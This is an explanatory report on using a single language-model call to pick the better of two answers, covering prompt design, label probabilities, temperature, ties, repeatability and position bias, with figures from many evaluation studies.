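# Using a strong language model to choose the better of two answers in a single call: how it works, where it errs, and how it is checked against gold labels

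## Background: asking one model which of two answers is better

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, usually text that other models wrote. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains a question and two candidate answers, and the judge returns the label of the answer it rates higher. Developers use these verdicts to compare AI systems, label training data and pick one answer out of several. The simplest version uses a single call, with a short instruction and no request for reasoning. It is the baseline for more elaborate methods.

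### What a language model does

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token, including the tokens in a judge's verdict. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. At temperature 1, it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so if the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" a probability of 0.3, repeating the call many times yields "A" about 70% of the time.

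### Why models came to grade other models

A program can grade a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters with an answer key, but much of what people ask chat assistants to do has no key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended, two-part questions. One asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A few lines of code could check the initial letters, but not whether the post is engaging. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little here because two good blog posts may have almost no phrases in common.

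Exam scores also missed changes that mattered in conversation. Zheng and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, a base model without chat training, and trained it further on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, went from 35.2 to 37.3. Its average mark on MT-Bench, out of ten, went from 2.74 to 5.95. (GPT-4 gave those marks, so they show what a model judge rewards and only indirectly what people like.)

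People can compare open-ended answers, but it takes time and money. For MT-Bench, 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes. The same team's public website, Chatbot Arena, used volunteers. A visitor puts one question to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply, and the site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. Volunteers are less useful when the answers are long professional documents. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable work tasks, experts from the relevant occupation needed over an hour on average for each comparison. The benchmark's developers therefore trained an experimental grader to imitate them. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

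### The 2023 design

Zheng and colleagues proposed using a strong general-purpose model to make the comparison and named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". They had used it in an earlier blog post, and other groups were working on similar methods, but the common form of the method goes back to their paper. They had reason to expect it to work, because developers often train chat models on human feedback, which should teach the models much of what people prefer.

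They described three variants, which can also be combined:

- In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie.
- In single answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, in their prompt from 1 to 10.
- In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference solution, for instance to a mathematics problem.

In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six systems make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single answer grading needs only one call per answer, but it may miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Reference-guided grading is possible only when a question has a reference solution.

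Their best judge, GPT-4, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time when neither side called a tie, although the order and length of the answers could sway all the judges they tested. Those judges were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, so their error rates should not be taken to describe a judge in 2026. The formats are still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, presents the same three as the common ones, with sample prompts much like those from 2023. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) classifies the formats slightly differently and adds listwise judging, in which the judge evaluates a whole list of answers at once.

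### A running example and the basic terms

Suppose the question is how many days March, April and May have together. One answer is flat: "There are 90 days in March, April and May together." The other is hedged: "I think there are 92, but I may have miscounted." The hedged answer is right, because the months have 31, 30 and 31 days.

A strong model should easily choose the better answer in this pair. The example is useful because the reader can check it, and because the number and the tone can change independently. The correct answer could be worded assertively ("There are 92 days"), and the wrong one could be hedged ("I think there are 90").

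Pairwise judging means showing the judge both answers and asking which is better. Pointwise judging, less often called single answer grading, means showing the judge one answer at a time and asking for a score or a correctness label. For example, the flat answer might get 2 out of 10 in one call and the hedged answer 8 in another. Comparing the scores also gives a preference, so the two formats can look interchangeable.

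In practice, pointwise and pairwise judging give different results. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared them on the same 7,000 pairs, with GPT-5 as the judge. Asked for a score from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and the two answers tied in 59.8% of pairs. Asked directly which answer was better, with a tie still allowed, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the pairwise prompt picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many answers that it had scored the same. Pointwise judging remains the natural choice where the task calls for an absolute mark, such as scoring one student's solution against a rubric (*RealMath-Eval*, 2026).

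A single-shot verdict comes from one call, with the answers shown in one order, and is not rechecked. If the prompt shows the flat answer as A and the hedged answer as B, and the judge returns "B", the hedged answer wins.

A bare instruction, such as "Which answer is better, A or B? Reply with one letter," asks only for the better answer, with no rubric, reference answer or required reasoning. The default pairwise prompt of 2023 also listed six qualities to consider, from helpfulness to level of detail, warned the judge against several biases, and required a short explanation before the verdict. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "Vanilla" judge that is closer to the bare instruction. Its prompt asks for the label of the better response, without requiring an explanation or offering a tie as an option, and the judge ran at temperature 0.

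A gold label is the choice that a benchmark treats as correct for a pair. It can come from human preference, from a checkable answer, or from deliberately making one of the two answers worse. For the question about the months, the gold label is the hedged answer, which can be checked against a calendar.

A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as tone, length or formatting, that can vary while the content stays the same. The words "I think" are a surface feature, because deleting them from an answer of 92 doesn't change the number.

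### What the verdicts are for

The most visible use is to compare systems. An evaluator collects two systems' answers to the same questions, has a judge model pick the better answer in each pair, and reports each system's share of wins. Comparing more than two systems this way produces a ranking. Each individual verdict matters little, as long as the mistakes do not all favor the same system.

Judges also label training data. *Introspective X Training* (2026) includes a pairwise procedure for sorting documents by how useful they would be for training a model. Each document is compared seven times, in random order, and the judge returns a winner or a tie with a short justification. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the wins and losses into one strength score per document, which the researchers convert into five quality levels. They designed this procedure for collections that had already been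 heavily filtered, where pointwise scores bunch together.

A judge can also supply the reward while a model trains, so that the model learns to produce answers the judge rates highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that this training took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one on the same hardware.

The third use is picking the best of several answers to one question, known as best-of-n selection. A system generates, say, four candidates and passes on only the one the judge prefers. This is more demanding than ranking systems, because a mistake on one question directly affects the person who asked it. Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain a judge achieves, where 0% is choosing at random and 100% is always choosing the best candidate. On 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, GPT-5's pointwise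 scores achieved 21.0%. With only two candidates, on the 7,000 pairs described above, pointwise scores achieved 21.1% and direct comparison 61.2%. Both two-candidate figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs matched a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. Direct comparison also did not always help when Landesberg tested it on four candidates with a limited number of calls.

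### Preferred answers and correct answers

For any of these jobs, a judge can be evaluated on whether it matches people's preferences or on whether it picks the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues measured how well judges match preferences. Tan and colleagues objected that crowd raters are unreliable on hard problems, where they may favour an answer that merely seems plausible or is longer, and built their benchmark from pairs in which only one answer is objectively correct.

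They also proposed an order of priority: an answer should follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then have an appealing style. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true, but it should lose to "Barcelona", which is false but addresses the question. When both answers address the question, as with the three months, the correct one should win regardless of tone.

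A judge can be very good at choosing the correct answer but poor at predicting which answer people prefer. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, chose the correct answer in 93.5% of the paper's test pairs from JudgeBench, but agreed with the human vote in only 59.0% of those from Arena-Expert, a set of votes from the Arena website. The older Llama 4 Maverick chose the correct answer in only 66.9% of the JudgeBench pairs, but matched Kimi K3's 59.0% on Arena-Expert.

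Some of that shortfall probably reflects disagreement about what makes an answer better, rather than error. One of the Arena prompts in the study reads "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One reply plays along, calling 11 a clever and humorous response though not mathematically correct. The other explains that the sum is 2 and that putting two digits side by side is not addition. The 21 judges split 10 to 11. Of seven human raters, four preferred the playful reply, one preferred the correction and two did not choose, but the original Arena voter had chosen the correction. Everyone who saw a difference in humour found the playful reply funnier, and everyone who saw a difference in rigour found the correction more rigorous. They disagreed about which quality the question called for, and checking facts or arithmetic can't settle that.

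The same gap appears when judges rank whole systems. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reported that LLM judges' preferences correlated closely with human preferences but only weakly with scores on conventional benchmarks, which use a fixed answer key.

Still, preference and correctness overlap, because people often prefer an answer for being right. Cao and colleagues caution against treating their datasets as purely one or the other. A voter who has counted the days in March, April and May will probably choose 92, even though that answer is hedged, while a voter who hasn't counted has little but the wording to judge by.

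## What happens in a single call, from prompt to verdict

To get one verdict, a program pastes the question and the two answers into a fixed template, sends the text to the model, and reads a label from the reply.

### The bare prompt

Tan and colleagues adapted their "Vanilla" prompt from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. The prompt is close to the shortest that will work. It opens with a role (a helpful assistant that evaluates outputs) and a goal (select the best output for the given instruction). It then attributes the outputs to two different AI chatbots, which is untrue in JudgeBench because a single model wrote both answers in each pair.

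The prompt then includes two prohibitions, "Do NOT provide any explanation for your choice" and "Do NOT say both / neither are good." The only permitted replies are "Output (a)" and "Output (b)". The question comes next, followed by the two answers under those same labels and a last line that repeats the request and the permitted replies.

The prompt never defines "better", so for the question about March, April and May, the model has no instruction to put the right number of days above a confident tone. Because the prompt bans explanations, the call takes less compute and the verdict is the first thing the model writes. Tan and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens for the reply, but the replies were far shorter.

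### The Arena-Hard prompt

Tan and colleagues also used the much longer judge prompt from the Arena-Hard leaderboard. It requires the judge to write its own answer to the question first. The judge must then compare both candidates with that answer, correct any mistakes, and consider whether the candidates are helpful, relevant and concise. It must also consider missing information and, where the question calls for it, creativity. If the question is ambiguous, the judge must treat asking the user for clarification as better than guessing.

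The verdict comes last, as one of five labels: A is significantly better, A is slightly better, a tie, B is slightly better, or B is significantly better. Tan and colleagues ignored the difference between "slightly" and "significantly", leaving three outcomes.

With this prompt, a judge given the months question would first write something like 31 + 30 + 31 = 92, then compute its verdict from text that includes that sum. With the bare prompt, an ordinary chat model has to do any adding inside the computation that produces the label. Reasoning models are an exception, since they can generate hidden reasoning before a one-word reply.

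The two prompts differ in several ways, so a difference in their accuracy does not show which part of the wording caused it. A prompt can, for instance, list criteria without asking for reasoning. JudgeBench also includes a prompt for the Skywork judges that keeps the six qualities and the bias warnings of the 2023 prompt but asks for the verdict directly.

### From probabilities to a verdict

The model's next-token probabilities come from raw scores called logits. "Output (a)" and "Output (b)" begin identically, so the choice falls at the letter.

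Suppose (a) is the flat answer of 90 days and (b) is the hedged answer of 92, and the model gives the letter "a" a logit of 11 and the letter "b" a logit of 13. The difference, 2, is the log-odds of (b), which is the natural logarithm of (b)'s probability divided by (a)'s. Since e² is about 7.4, (b) is about 7.4 times as probable as (a). If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of (b) is 7.4 / 8.4, or about 0.88. In general, log-odds of d give a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

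| Log-odds of (b) | Probability of (b) | Verdict at temperature 0 | Chance that two calls at temperature 1 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | (a) | 47% |
| 0.04 | 0.51 | (b) | 50% |
| 2 | 0.88 | (b) | 21% |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | (b) | 2% |

At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), only the sign of the log-odds matters, so a probability of 0.51 for (b) gives the same verdict as 0.99. At other temperatures, the log-odds are divided by the temperature before being converted to a probability. At temperature 0.5, log-odds of 2 become 4, and the probability of (b) rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

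These are next-token probabilities. They match the chance that a verdict is correct only if the judge is calibrated, meaning, for example, that verdicts with a probability of 0.88 are right 88% of the time. Calibration has to be checked against gold labels.

### What the discarded probabilities are worth

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares greedy decoding, which takes the most probable judgment, with averaging all possible judgments, weighted by their probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three much smaller judges on pairs from MT-Bench and from RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

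The gain from averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, is easiest to see in pointwise judging, where the judge scores each answer separately. If the judge gives the flat answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4, and the hedged answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, the most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 6.6 and 7.4. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning, its most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the averages were 72% accurate. Over the whole benchmark, using averages instead of the most probable scores raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%.

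A single pairwise call with two labels offers no such gain, because the label with more than half the probability wins under either rule. Wang and colleagues improved pairwise judging by making two calls, one with each order of the answers, and averaging the probabilities before deciding. If the answer of 92 gets 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, two separate verdicts cancel out, but with averaging it wins with 0.65. Averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 89.7% to 90.5% without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker judge, went from 68.9% to 74.2% with reasoning.

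In a single call, the probability can also indicate how close the decision was. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a system that relies on this. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for every permitted label and no text. The system accepts JEV's verdict when the top probability is high and otherwise sends the case to GPT-6, which costs far more. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. For pairs, they averaged JEV's confidence over both orders of the answers. On 1,610 test pairs, the system sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone.

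Confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones less well when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. On those pairs, a randomly chosen wrong verdict from JEV had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one 76% of the time, compared with 84% on pairs with matched styles.

A judge can also state its confidence as a number, as GPT-6 did in this study. The model generates this number as text, and it may not match the probability of the label token. In single calls on preference pairs, 25–41% of GPT-6's errors came with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 12–21% of JEV's.

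### Asking for reasoning before the verdict

Wang and colleagues also tested each judge with and without asking it for a short explanation before the verdict. The explanation made the verdict much more certain. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one, with the options placed on a scale from 0 to 1.

Once the model has written, for example, that the first answer adds up the days wrongly, the label is almost settled. The uncertainty lies earlier, in which explanation the model happens to write, and the label's probability no longer reflects it. A probability of 0.99 after an explanation is therefore a weaker sign of certainty than 0.99 in a call that asks only for the label.

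The effect of an explanation on accuracy depended on the format. When the judges gave scores and the researchers averaged them, accuracy was higher without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. When the judges named the better of two answers, the explanation usually helped, and the small models depended on it heavily. GPT-4o was more accurate without an explanation on RewardBench (90.5% versus 88.6%) but more accurate with one on MT-Bench (87.3% versus 85.9%). Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt per format and did not include models trained to reason at length, so these results are weak evidence about the reasoning judges of 2026.

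### Ties and forced choices

If both answers gave 92 days in equally good prose, neither would be better, but the bare prompt would still require the judge to return (a) or (b). A reader could not tell from the label alone that the pair had no clear winner.

Tan and colleagues ran Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on their 350 pairs in both orders, making 700 calls per prompt. It chose the first answer 624 times with the bare prompt and declared a tie 618 times with the Arena-Hard prompt. One answer in every pair was correct, and it came first in exactly half of the calls, so neither pattern can reflect quality. The model evidently could not tell the answers apart, and the prompt determined whether it mostly chose the first answer or declared a tie.

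Offering a tie has a drawback too. PandaLM, an early model trained for judging, returned a tie in 479 of its 700 calls on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with two, three and five labels and found that two gave the best accuracy overall, but their accuracy test contained no true ties, which favours a prompt that forbids them. When they measured how closely GPT-4o's graded verdicts matched the average human vote on MT-Bench, with split votes and ties included, five labels did best.

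Judges also pick winners when they could declare a tie. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge each of 29 pairs of deliberately close answers 50 times. The prompt allowed a tie, but GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict was not a tie for any pair, and GPT-4.1-mini's was a tie for only three. When the same judges scored the answers separately out of ten, the average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

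Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can create a winner where there is no real difference. That may be true of some of these pairs, but similar scores don't prove it. The scores averaged above 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to separate good answers, and in Landesberg's comparison, GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two answers it had scored the same.

### Unreadable replies

Sometimes the reply contains no permitted label. Replies that Tan and colleagues could not interpret included "10/10", "Neither A nor B" and "3". One version of Prometheus 2, a family of models trained for judging, produced 246 such replies in 700 calls. With the Arena-Hard prompt, the judge can also reach its output limit before giving a verdict. If their program found no verdict, Tan and colleagues let the judge continue once.

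Researchers score unreadable replies differently. Wang and colleagues treat an unreadable pairwise reply as a tie, which earns half a point, while Li and colleagues count it as an error. Suppose a judge gets 90 of 100 pairs right, 4 wrong, and gives unreadable replies to the other 6. Its accuracy is 90% if the unreadable replies count as errors, 93% if they count as ties, and 95.7% if the evaluator drops them.

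Constraining the judge's reply can prevent unreadable verdicts. Wang and colleagues wrote the beginning of the reply for the smaller models without reasoning, then read the label's probability at the next token. Li and colleagues made most of their hosted judges reply in a fixed data format. Both methods guarantee or encourage a readable verdict, but a judge that would have written "Neither A nor B" now returns an ordinary label.

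### Repeating the same call

Test-retest reliability is how often a judge repeats its verdict on identical input. For a bare call, it can be calculated from the label probabilities. A judge that gives (b) a probability of 0.88 returns (b) twice with probability 0.88 × 0.88 and (a) twice with probability 0.12 × 0.12, so two calls agree 79% of the time.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each on 761 pairs of two-turn MT-Bench conversations, at temperature 0.6. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs. On the rest, at most two of the three runs agreed, so the average agreement between two runs was between 61% and 74%.

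They also computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.265 for Llama-3.1-70B to 0.563 for Qwen3-32B, well below the usual standard of 0.8. But different human raters reached only 0.478 on the same data, so some of the pairs probably had no clear winner. The prompt also allowed ties and asked for an explanation before the verdict, which gives two runs more chances to differ.

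Pointwise scores also vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score each answer ten times at temperature 0.7. The steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time. Averaging over the score probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, removes this variation because it involves no random draw.

Yagubyan's main prompt is closer to a bare instruction, naming four qualities and asking for exactly one label. At temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of calls disagreed with the judge's majority verdict on the same pair. (Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, a term more often used for verdicts that change when the answers swap places.) The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate per pair was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge 8 of the 29 pairs exceeded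 20%. Because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between calls, these figures combine random variation with any effect of order.

Yagubyan then asked how many calls it takes to get a stable majority, by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the 50 calls:

- One call matched the 50-call majority 86.6% of the time.
- About 3 calls were enough for a 90% match on average, and 11 for 95%.
- On the 15 least stable pairs, a 90% match took 15 calls, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

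Pairs differ because extra calls help little when the judge is nearly indifferent. If a judge picks (b) with probability 0.88, a majority of three calls picks it 96% of the time. If the probability is 0.51, a majority of 11 calls picks (b) only 53% of the time, and a majority of 101 calls only 58%. The average of 11 comes from 29 close pairs and two small models from one company, so it is not a general rule. The target in this exercise was the judge's own majority, which can be wrong.

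A different prompt can change that majority. Yagubyan tried a second prompt on ten of the questions and found a different majority in 5 of 20 cases. The paper describes the two prompts as equivalent, but the second one also tells the judge to think step by step. With 20 calls per prompt, some majorities on close pairs would have changed by chance anyway.

### What temperature 0 fixes

At temperature 0, identical calls should give identical verdicts. In Yagubyan's test, setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of calls that disagreed with the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the way providers run their models. Computers round numbers as they add them, so processing a request alongside different requests can slightly change the logits. This could reverse a verdict when the two labels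 are almost equally probable. Yagubyan did not test this explanation, and if the order of the answers still varied between calls, that could account for some of the remaining disagreement.

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to the wrong answer, 90 days. It will choose that answer in 70% of calls at temperature 1 and in every call at temperature 0, so repeating the call at temperature 0 won't reveal the error. If the right answer had the 0.7 probability instead, temperature 0 would eliminate the errors that occur in 30% of calls at temperature 1.

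Voting over repeated calls adds little when the judge outputs only a label and the order of the answers is fixed. A large number of votes at temperature 1 will settle on the more probable label, which temperature 0 returns in one call. This no longer holds when the judge writes out its reasoning, because each run can then reason differently, and the single run at temperature 0 may not reach the most common verdict.

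Haldar and Hockenmaier found that voting helped slightly in a related task, deciding whether a single summary was consistent with its source. Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, averaged 79.4% in single runs with sampling, 79.2% without sampling, and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs.

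## How the order of the two answers changes the verdict

Language model judges often choose a different answer when the order of the two answers in the prompt is swapped. A judge that weighed only content would choose the same answer in either order. If one answer is better, one of the two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so an evaluator can find errors of this kind without gold labels.

### Position bias and flip rate

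Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the first or second answer shown, whatever its content. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places, so measuring it takes two calls per pair, one in each order. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists similar measures under other names. "Position consistency" is how often the judge keeps its choice after a swap, "conflict rate" is how often it changes it, and "preference fairness" is how much the judge favours one position.

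Two judges with the same flip rate can differ in position bias. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, with no ties, and changes its verdict on 20 of them when the order is swapped. If it picks the first-shown answer both times on all 20, it picks the first-shown answer in 120 of the 200 calls, or 60%. If it picks the first-shown answer both times on 10 of those pairs and the second-shown answer both times on the other 10, the overall split is 50%, and the judge has no net position bias. Without ties, the share of calls in which a judge picks the first-shown answer can differ from 50% by at most half its flip rate.

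When swapping the two answers changes a judge's verdicts, the changes can mostly favor one position or split almost evenly between the two. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Each judge saw every pair of summaries in both orders and had to choose one each time. When the prompt put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its choice on 53% of the pairs. It chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of the pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-OSS-120b changed its choice on 24% of the pairs, favoring the first position on 11% and the second on 12%.

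If the judge model consistently favors the first answer, the system that is always listed first gains an advantage. If the order instead shifts verdicts toward the first answer as often as toward the second, neither system gains an advantage on average, but any single verdict is just as doubtful.

### A model of the pull

We can model the effect of order using the log-odds from the previous section. Let d be the judge's estimate of how much better answer A is than answer B, and let b be its bias toward the first answer shown (negative if the bias is toward the second). The log-odds of choosing the first answer are d + b when A is shown first and −d + b when B is shown first.

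When A comes first, the log-odds of A are therefore d + b. When B comes first, its advantage is −d, so the log-odds of B are −d + b and those of A are d − b.

Statisticians have used order terms like this in models of paired comparisons since the 1970s. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies one to LLM judges, with a separate b for each judge.

At temperature 0, the judge chooses A in both orders only if d + b and d − b are both positive, which means d is larger than |b|. It chooses B in both orders if d is below −|b|. When |d| is smaller than |b|, the verdict flips with the order, because the judge chooses whichever answer is in the favoured slot.

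If the judge's log-odds for A are d = 0.3 without any order effect, and the pull toward the first answer is b = 0.4, then A wins when shown first, with log-odds of 0.7 and a probability of 0.67, but loses when shown second, with log-odds of −0.1 and a probability of 0.48. The average of the two probabilities is about 0.57, which favours A, the answer the judge would have chosen without the pull.

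| Advantage of A (d) | Pull to first slot (b) | Probability of A, shown first | Probability of A, shown second | Average | Winner in each order at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 | A, A |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.57 | A, B |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.57 | B, A |
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | A, B |

The top row could be the question about March, April and May, where the judge in the earlier example favoured 92 days with log-odds of 2. A pull of 0.4 changes the probability slightly but not the verdict. Flips happen when the judge finds the two answers close or when its pull is very strong.

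One call cannot show how much of the log-odds comes from the answers themselves (d) and how much from the pull of their order (b). Log-odds of 0.7 could mean d = 0.7 with no pull, or d = 0.3 with a pull of 0.4. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model of the same form and shows that a second call in the other order separates the two. If the log-odds for A are 0.7 in the first order and −0.1 in the second, half the sum gives d = 0.3 and half the difference gives b = 0.4.

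### When a flip is not caused by position

Random sampling also produces flips. At temperature 1, a judge with d = 0.3 and b = 0.4 picks different winners in the two orders 51% of the time. With no position bias (b = 0), it would still do so 49% of the time. A flip rate measured at temperature 1 is therefore weak evidence of position bias unless the evaluator also repeats calls in the same order.

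*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) runs this check on four small open-weight judges, each set to always output its most probable token. On 100 pairs from JudgeBench, repeating the call in the same order changed no verdicts. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, so the order must have caused those changes.

Judges behind a commercial interface can be less consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two hosted judges at temperature 0 gave differing verdicts across identical calls on about 21% and 7.5% of items. Some of the flips in a study of hosted judges will therefore come from this inconsistency rather than from the order of the answers.

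The model also simplifies by giving each judge a single position bias, b. If b were the same for every pair, every flip at temperature 0 would go to the same slot, and only noise could produce GPT-OSS-120b's even split. The bias evidently varies from pair to pair, and for some judges it changes sign.

Data from Shaik and colleagues support the same conclusion. If b were constant and positive, a verdict could flip only if the first-shown answer had won with log-odds below 2b, so one could tell from a single call which verdicts were at risk. In their experiment, the gap between the two labels' logits correctly ranked a flipping pair against a stable one only 52–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, their judges wrote brief reasoning before the verdict, which tends to make the label probabilities less informative.

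### The 2023 test

Zheng and colleagues tested position bias on pairs of answers chosen to be hard to tell apart. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench twice, at temperature 0.7, and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. The judges could declare a tie.

GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of the pairs and never the second, while GPT-4 favoured the first on 30.0% and the second on 5.0%.

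Zheng and colleagues used nearly identical answers, which made d close to zero, so even a small pull toward one position could decide the verdict. They note that people sometimes could not tell the answers apart either. The percentages apply to these near-duplicates, and the same judges would have flipped their verdicts less often on answers of clearly different quality.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. The longer prompt made each call four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

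### Judges of 2024 to 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on existing benchmarks, at temperature 0 and with built-in reasoning off or minimal where possible. They measured position bias on MT-Bench as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 0.5. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

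Newer or more expensive models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for GPT-4o from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as the least biased judge, had a bias of 0.125.

These bias figures may be misleading because the judges could also declare ties. If a tie counts as a call the first answer did not win, a judge that often declares ties will look biased even if it favours neither slot. Something like this may have happened, because for nine of the 17 judges with both measurements, the bias is more than half the flip rate. That would be impossible if ties were not allowed and both were measured on the same calls. The figures are also absolute values, so they do not show which slot a judge favoured.

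Flip rates avoid this problem. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. When a judge cannot tell which answer is correct, it finds little difference between them, so d is small and the order can decide the verdict. This would explain why Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6, which chose the correct answer in nearly all the JudgeBench pairs, fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

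A judge with little overall position bias can still change its verdict on some pairs when the two answers are swapped. Kimi K2.5 had a position bias of only 0.004, but its verdict flipped on 9.5% of the MT-Bench pairs. Minimax M2.7 had a bias of 0.020 and a flip rate of 18.1%, but some of its flips were probably random, because it also repeated its own verdicts less reliably than the other judges.

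*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) is more optimistic. Across five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, the gap between the first slot's share of wins and the second's was at most 0.04, which Soumik calls negligible. But the test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge could pass by noticing that the answers were the same. The judges of 2023 always declared identical answers a tie, according to Zheng and colleagues, yet they often changed their verdict when the order was swapped if the wording differed a little. Soumik's result therefore does not rule out a substantial order effect on close pairs that are not identical.

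### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

The two judges with the strongest position bias in the 21-judge study, Qwen 3 8B (0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125), gave almost the same verdicts when they were rerun. Their test-retest reliability was 0.992 and 0.988, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox".

A judge can return the same verdict every time a prompt is repeated and still be biased by the order of the answers. A test-retest check keeps the answers in the same slots, so position affects every call in the same way. Suppose the judge favors A by d = 0.3 on content and favors whichever answer comes first by b = 0.4. At temperature 0, a hundred calls with A first would all return A, and a hundred with B first would all return B. The judge is perfectly reliable within each order, but its verdict on this pair depends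 entirely on the order. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability and the largest possible position bias.

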